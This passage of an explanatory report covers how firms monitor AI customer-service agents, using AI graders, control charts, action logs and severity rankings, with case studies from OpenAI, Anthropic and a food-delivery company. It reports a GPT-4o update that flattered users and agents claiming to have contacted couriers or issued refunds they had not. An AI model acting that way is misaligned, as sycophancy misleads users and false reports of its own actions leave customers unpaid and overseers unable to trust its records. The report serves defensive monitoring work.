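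Firms can instead start from human judgements and use the AI's grades to refine them. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random contacts and find that 15% contain a wrong answer. The AI grader flags 14% of those contacts but 16% of all contacts, so the sample was probably a little better than average. The simplest version of the method adds the two-point difference to the reviewers' 15%, for an estimate of 17%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also recommends treating human ratings as the quantity to estimate and AI ratings as a cheap supplement.

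How accurate are real graders? The evidence on service conversations is mixed, and much of it concerns older models:

- At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues tuned graders on four yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent had verified what the customer entered. The graders matched the majority of three analysts 73–89% of the time. The 89% comes from a test set of only about 27 conversations, and always giving the commoner answer would have scored 78%.
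- *Testing the Testers* (2025) found that three commercial platforms graded voice-agent calls with 63%, 76% and 87% accuracy.
- In the Alibaba experiment, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports close agreement between AI and human labels of customers' mood and urgency. Some errors arose because the AI had not received the full history of the case.

Accuracy and agreement are poor measures when faults are rare, since a grader that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate at the invented firm. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people label the same 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food orders. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but on only eight of the 16 in which at least one of them saw a defect. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, in software tasks, combining the labels of people who disagree can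 make AI graders appear to match or surpass humans. A firm should therefore check what share of known faults its grader catches.

Zhang and colleagues also found that an automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review had confirmed 23 defects. When nothing is flagged, the correction formula gives zero or less, so it can't be used to estimate the defect rate. But the result is little evidence of what AI graders can detect. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring form had no category for faults such as a wrong order total, and the check that could block a release did not use the grader's scores. The firm could have learned of many of these defects by reading the grader's notes. The researchers had also generated the conversations to include many hard cases.

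### Telling a worse service from a stricter grader

A grader's score, like any other figure, rises and falls by chance. A control chart helps a firm decide which movements to investigate. The firm plots the figure each week, with a centre line at its usual level and limits three standard deviations above and below. For a rate p based on n contacts, the limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The invented firm receives about 23,000 contacts a week. If 12% normally lead to a repeat contact, the limits are about 11.4% and 12.6%, and chance alone should take the rate outside them only about once in 370 weeks. A jump to 14% would show in the first week. A rise of 0.05 percentage points a week would take about three months to cross the upper limit, so some charts add up small deviations to catch gradual increases sooner. Holidays, price rises and outages make the rate vary more than the formula allows,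 so a firm should widen the limits to match its own history.

Control charts can work for rare harm if the firm has a reliable count of cases. If it normally discovers 50 wrongly frozen accounts a month, the upper limit is about 71, and a rise to 100 would exceed it in the first month. The human comparison group would take five months to detect the same doubling. But the chart doesn't show whether the AI system caused the rise. And if the firm starts the chart after automating, a service that was bad from the first day will look stable.

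A change in who does the grading can also shift the scores when the service has not changed, or keep them steady when it has. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. The agent does not serve customers in the usual sense, but the measurement problem is the same. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second joined in May and scored about half of each later batch.

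On the main quality index, the second reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. As a result, the raw average barely moved over the five months. After adjusting for who had scored each recording, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. The first reviewer's scores alone also show a clear improvement. If the second reviewer had been more lenient than the first, the unadjusted average could have hidden a decline.

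The adjustment was possible only because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. The basic model is

score = quality of the agent in that batch + strictness of the reviewer + noise

Within a batch, the agent's quality is the same for both reviewers, so the average difference between their scores measures how much they differ in strictness. This assumes that neither gets harder recordings and that their standards don't drift together. A firm also can't correct for strictness by subtracting the same number from all of a strict reviewer's scores, because the difference can depend on the type of problem. The second reviewer was much harsher about delays than the first but flagged fewer critical failures.

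Zhang and Esposito add that an update to an AI grader can shift scores, just as a new reviewer can. A firm can check for this by having the old and new versions grade the same few hundred stored transcripts before it switches.

Their study also gives a rough guide to how often a firm should check. The agent's quality sometimes changed when the firm's records showed no new release. They estimate that after about five weeks without a review, the firm could no longer tell whether a change in quality as large as the one from its biggest release had occurred. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from one to 21 weeks, and depends on a few sudden jumps.

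The reviewers cost $7,806 a month. As an independent check, Zhang and Esposito looked at support tickets and found that tickets about interviews had fallen by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical problems. This supports the adjusted scores over the raw ones, although the mix of job applicants had also changed.

The table matches each kind of loss to the methods most likely to find it.

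| Kind of loss | Methods most likely to find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More repeat contacts or effort than with staff | Human comparison group, with contacts linked across channels | Too small for rare harm |
| Customers who give up | Call-backs to a random sample of those who don't return | Some can't be reached or won't answer |
| Wrong answers that customers believe | Test customers, and expert review of answers | Covers only the questions somebody chose |
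| Rare serious harm of a known kind | Targeted reading, and checks of account records | Misses harm elsewhere |
| Rare serious harm of an unknown kind | AI grader with human follow-up, complaint texts and staff reports | Many false flags, and no reliable rate |
| Worse service for one group | Extra sampling from that group, with reweighting | The firm may not know who belongs to it |
| Decline after launch | Control chart, with graders who overlap | Doesn't identify the cause |

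## What changes when the service is run by AI agents that can act?

Firms can reasonably check a chatbot that only answers questions by reading its transcripts. This works poorly for an AI agent that issues refunds, because "your refund is on its way" looks the same whether or not the agent has issued the refund. Trial results also go out of date sooner for agents, because an update may change how they behave.

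Most other lessons from earlier automation still apply. Customers who give up on an AI agent leave as little trace as those who gave up on a phone menu. A good average can still hide 100 frozen accounts, and an AI agent that takes the easy cases will still look better than the staff. Human comparison groups and AI graders have the same uses and weaknesses as before.

### How agents differ from earlier automation

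A customer can doubt a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent's error can take effect at once. The agent may refund the wrong order or cancel a delivery, and undoing the mistake can cause fresh harm, for instance if the firm takes back a refund that the customer has already spent. Bank of America's fraud filter also acted on accounts, but it followed three fixed warning signs. An agent chooses its actions during an open conversation, so its designers can't list every situation in which it might act wrongly. Although a wrongful refusal leaves no payment to find, wrong actions usually leave a record in another system, such as the payment ledger, which makes them easier to find than wrong answers in one respect.

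An agent also repeats the same fault in every conversation that triggers it. Suppose each of the invented firm's 150 service staff has a 5% chance of misreading a new refund rule. Seven or eight of them will probably misread it, harming about 5% of the customers the rule affects. If one AI agent with the same 5% chance serves all these customers, there is a 95% chance that it harms none of them and a 5% chance that it harms them all. The expected harm is the same, but if the agent misreads the rule, it harms about 20 times as many customers as the staff's errors probably would.

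Phone menus repeat their faults too, but a tester can follow most of a menu's paths. An agent's fault may appear only when a customer uses certain wording and the account contains certain data. But once engineers find the fault, they can correct it for everyone at once, whereas the firm would have to find and retrain the seven or eight staff.

An agent's behaviour can change overnight, unlike the habits of a whole staff, after a change to the model, the prompt, the firm's written policies or the software that connects them. A newer model isn't always better for a particular firm. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that some teams keep old models running because new ones can break the way their agents work.

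Finally, the agent may write the records that the firm uses to judge it. If it ends each chat by filing a note such as "refund issued", a manager who counts those notes is counting the agent's own claims. The problem predates AI, since IRS employees chose the outcome codes for their own chats, but phone menus never produced descriptions of their own work. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes screening a food-delivery company's stored conversations for defects, such as the agent claiming to have contacted the courier when it had not. An agent with the same fault might record a refund it had never issued, and the firm's records would then show no sign that the customer was still owed money.

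The remedy is to log every message, lookup and action as it happens, along with the version of the prompt in use. Being able to do this is the main advantage of agents over people, since a call recording doesn't show what a member of staff looked up before answering. The log is trustworthy only if the surrounding systems write it, rather than the agent. It also holds a lot of personal data, so the firm has to restrict who can read it.

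### Faults that AI developers missed in their own products

AI developers know more about testing these models than almost any firm that buys them, yet their tests have missed faults in models they released. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

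OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model did well in most tests on stored questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on 25 April, realised by the 27th that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

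One of the changes had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also relies on in its trials with users. A model that has learned to please raters will do well in a trial that measures how pleased they are. A firm that tunes its service agent on satisfaction scores therefore needs to judge it by another measure, such as whether refunds were correct.

OpenAI now says it will block a launch based on testers' judgement, even if the trial figures look good. The policy would have stopped this update, but it may also delay many harmless ones. OpenAI gives no figures on how often testers' doubts are unfounded.

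Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a different kind of fault, three infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. The bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters into some outputs, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

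Users reported the bugs that Anthropic's evaluations had missed. The first reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, so Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

An agent may call its model many times for one customer. If a refund takes ten requests and faults occur at random in 0.8% of requests, about 8% of refunds will include at least one faulty request. At a fault rate of 16%, the share rises to 83%. Many of those refunds would still come out right, but a firm that tracks only the rate per request will underestimate how many customers are exposed.

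Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced two months of complaints to three changes in the software around its coding agent. The models themselves were not at fault:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users soon found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports.
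- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.
- Changes to the prompt reduced quality by 3%, too little for Anthropic's narrow set of tests to detect.

InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff missed the problems partly because they used different versions of the product than the public did. Anthropic has promised to have more staff use the public version, test every prompt change more broadly, and release changes gradually.

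Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, found some of the same symptoms in logs. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions and found that the agent had moved from researching before it edited code to editing straight away. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all her claims, but it closely fits the symptoms. A service firm could look for a similar change, for example by counting how often its agent checks the order before deciding on a refund.

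Users of Anthropic's coding agent, like Cursor's customers, could compare their experiences online. Customers usually can't do this when an agent wrongly refuses them a refund, so a service firm should expect a later and weaker warning than Anthropic got.

### What organisations do now

Many organisations rely on people to check their agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in full or pilot use. Of the 31 people who answered the question about checking, 74% used human review, 52% used AI graders and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the true share using human review could be anywhere from 57% to 86% even in a random sample. The sample was not random, since many participants came from the researchers' own networks, and the data are now more than a year old.

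Human review is also easier in most of those systems than at a help desk. Just over half served the organisation's own employees, and two-thirds could take minutes or longer to respond. An engineer can read an agent's suggestion before carrying it out, but a customer in a chat sees the answer before any reviewer does. The interviewed teams that used AI graders sent low-confidence answers to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of test tasks with known answers.

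Many teams limited the harm from errors by restricting what the agent could do. Some agents could only read data, some had to pass rule-based checks before their changes took effect, and some needed a person's approval at critical steps. These limits are more dependable than monitoring because they work even when nobody notices the error. They also reduce the savings from automation, which gives a firm a reason to loosen them.

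A firm that buys monitoring software will find little published evidence that it works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and most of the rest were vendors' websites. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live use. Product pages rarely contain studies, and some vendors may have good results they haven't published, but a buyer can't tell which vendors those are.

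The review also found that software now does much of the data collection, problem detection and alerting, while people still do much of the monitoring setup, investigation and response. No source covered a whole system from incoming data to business results. This gap is serious for a refund agent because an error may start with an outdated order record and become visible only when a customer complains.

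### Tracking variation and ranking failures by severity

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, propose that organisations track how much an agent's results vary, as well as their average. They use the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

Suppose a firm replays the same valid $40 claim 20 times with each of two agents. One refunds $40 every time, and the other refunds nothing in ten runs and $80 in the other ten. Both average $40, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is zero for the first and one for the second. The coefficient doesn't show whether the refunds are correct, because an agent that refunded $10 every time would also score zero.

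The other part of the proposal ranks each failure by its consequences, using four levels adapted from a US military safety standard. The last column of the table applies these levels to refunds.

| Level | Response | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop automated processing and alert managers | Refunds go to strangers' accounts |
| Critical | A person reviews the result before anyone relies on it | The agent refuses a valid $400 claim |
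| Marginal | Reviewers check samples from time to time | The right decision comes with a confusing explanation |
| Negligible | Software handles it, or it waits | The agent misspells a product name |

Boston and colleagues tested the method on an early-stage agent system that checks audit documents. They created files for 120 fictional companies and planted one error in the files of 100. They also ran the system on a clean version of those 100 companies' files, for 220 runs in all. The monitoring software produced 10,453 findings and sent 243 of them, about 2%, to people.

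That would save reviewers a lot of time if the 243 findings were the right ones, but 220 of them came from a flaw in the test setup, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. The study doesn't establish how many of the remaining 23 deserved attention. The researchers also expected variation to distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. It didn't, because the system applied an invoice template to every kind of document, so its output looked equally bad with or without an error.

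The monitoring software detected that template fault, producing about 46 nearly identical findings in every run. But it rated each one as marginal and sent none to a person, although the fault was one reason the system could not find the planted errors. The test rated findings by severity alone. The full method also includes how often a failure occurs and how much it affects, which might have raised the rating. When a service agent repeats its mistakes, the rating also has to reflect the number of customers affected, because a $5 error that is marginal once becomes serious if it happens 10,000 times.

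The test therefore supports less than the proposal claims. It shows that monitoring can expose a fault that occurs in every run, but it provides no evidence that tracking variation finds occasional errors or that the severity ranking picks the right cases for people to read.

### Keeping wrong actions separate from tone

Jiang and colleagues describe a live system at Keeta, a food-delivery company owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta runs an agent that handles late orders, missing items and refunds in seven countries and regions. The company wants to replace the OpenAI model behind the agent with a smaller model of its own, which would cut the cost of serving each order by about 70%. Each new version has to pass through two checks before it can go live.

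In the first check, the agent handles 559 simulated cases with an AI system playing the customer. It passes a case only if it meets all three conditions:

pass = took the required steps AND did nothing forbidden AND left the order in the right state

The agent gets no credit for politeness. A refund counts only if the simulated business system has carried it out, so the agent can't pass by saying that it has paid.

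In the second check, another AI model searches the records of those conversations for bad decisions, and each one counts only if an independent review confirms it. This check covers language and manner as well as policy. Jiang and colleagues say they report violations of business rules separately from softer faults, so that pleasant language can't make up for an invalid action.

One real conversation shows why the separation is useful. A customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for an order that was never confirmed. The agent looked up an older order from a different restaurant. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged that the customer meant the new order, then displayed the old one again for confirmation. The reply was polite and showed that the agent had understood, but the action was wrong. The order-lookup tool had also returned the old order, so retraining the model might not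 have fixed the fault.

A second conversation looked worse, but the agent handled it correctly. The customer was frustrated, and the agent never said what had happened to the refund. But the customer had not yet selected an order, and the rules allowed the agent only to ask for one. A reviewer who judged by the customer's mood would have marked this conversation as the failure instead of the first.

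Over five updates to Keeta's model, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed bad decision fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the OpenAI model. But Keeta's model failed more of the 559 cases in the first check, about 33 compared with about 18 for the OpenAI model. Among real customers who left a rating, the share giving four or five stars was 1.7 percentage points higher with Keeta's model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bad-decision figures are minimums because they count only confirmed cases, and the company hasn't yet measured how closely its simulation resembles real conversations.

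Simulated and real results also moved in opposite directions at one point. The first update improved the model on both checks, yet its satisfaction score went from 4.6 to 8.0 points behind the OpenAI model's. That period had few ratings, so this may be chance, but it is a good reason to keep testing with real customers.

The best evidence for using separate measures comes from a version of the agent that Keeta did not deploy. After a different kind of training, it handed conversations to staff in the first turn. Because it made hardly any decisions, it made few bad ones (1.88%), fewer than the deployed version. It would have ranked above the deployed version on that measure alone, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

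When Keeta decides whether to promote a new version, however, it averages the pass rate with the share of conversations free of bad decisions. The latest version passed 94.1% of cases, down from 95.2%, but still advanced because the share of conversations with bad decisions fell by more. Bad decisions can include faults of language, so a version could in principle advance by being more polite even if it issued more wrong refunds. Keeta also requires a test with real customers and a person's approval, which may catch such a case. A simpler safeguard would be to reject any version that breaks more business rules than the last one.

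### A monitoring plan for one refund agent

Suppose the invented firm's agent handles 200 refund requests a day. It normally approves 140, at an average of $40, and refuses 60, so it pays out about $5,600 a day. The table shows what the firm should log and which system should write each entry.

| What to log | Written by | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every message, including promises to the customer | Chat software | Misunderstandings and false promises |
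| Versions of the model, prompt and refund policy | Release software | Whether a fault began with a change |
| Order details the agent looked up | Order system | Decisions based on the wrong order |
| Amount, order and receiving account of each refund | Payment system | Missing, duplicate or misdirected refunds |
| Each refusal and the rule behind it | Agent, for reviewers to check against the order | Valid claims that the agent refused |
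| Returns, complaints and failed payments over the next 30 days | Customer database | Harm that appears later |

Every hour, software should compare the refunds that AI agents have promised with the payments made. This costs little and covers every refund, so reviewers don't need to read transcripts to find customers who never got their money. They can review the agents' decisions instead.

A person should approve any refund above, say, $200 before the agent pays it. Each day, reviewers should also read ten random refusals, five random approvals and five cases that an AI grader flags as suspicious or borderline. At ten minutes each and $30 an hour, reviewing these 20 cases costs $100 a day. Reviewers read more refusals because the payment system has no record of them and a wrongful refusal makes the firm's costs look better.

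Before changing the model, prompt or policy, the firm should replay stored requests with known answers, several times each, and check both the average result and how much the results vary. It can then try the new version on a small share of customers. To be fairly sure of catching a fault that affects one decision in 20, reviewers again need to read 59 decisions. That takes six days with 5% of customers on the new version, and just over one day with 25%. A larger trial finds the fault sooner but exposes more customers each day.

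The firm should also decide in advance what will stop the agent, because a manager with a savings target will be tempted to explain a bad figure away. It could stop the agent from making decisions when any of these happens:

- The payment system shows one refund to the wrong person's account.
- Payments reach $10,000 in a day.
- Three promised refunds are missing from the payment system on the same day.
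- Reviewers confirm two wrongful refusals with the same cause.

A weaker signal can trigger an investigation instead. With 200 requests a day and a normal refusal rate of 30%, the control-chart limits are about 41 and 79 refusals. Chance alone should push the daily count outside these limits only about once a year.

After a firm stops the agent from acting, the agent can still collect details, but staff have to make the decisions. At ten minutes each, 200 requests a day take 33 hours of staff time, the work of about five full-time employees. A firm that has already cut those jobs can stop the agent only by making every customer wait, so it will be slower to do so.

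Now suppose that a manager rewords the refund policy and nobody tests the change. The agent starts measuring delivery delays in working days instead of calendar days, and refuses 20 valid claims a day. Every payment it makes is still correct. It explains each refusal politely, many customers believe it, and the firm pays out $800 less a day.

Refusals rise to about 80 a day and will exceed the upper limit on roughly half of days. The daily review is more reliable. A random sample of 10 of the 80 refusals has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20 wrongful ones, and a 77% chance of including at least two, which is enough to halt the agent on the first day. The review works only if reviewers check the delivery date in the order system. If they accept the agent's stated reason, that the parcel was not yet late, every refusal will look correct.

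The firm can then search its log for every claim the agent refused under the new wording, apply the right rule, and pay the customers it owes without waiting for them to complain. It could not have done this if staff had misread the policy and left only brief notes. But some customers will have asked whether a late parcel qualified, received a wrong "no", and never made a claim. They appear in neither the refusals nor the payments, so the firm also needs test customers who ask the question without making a claim.
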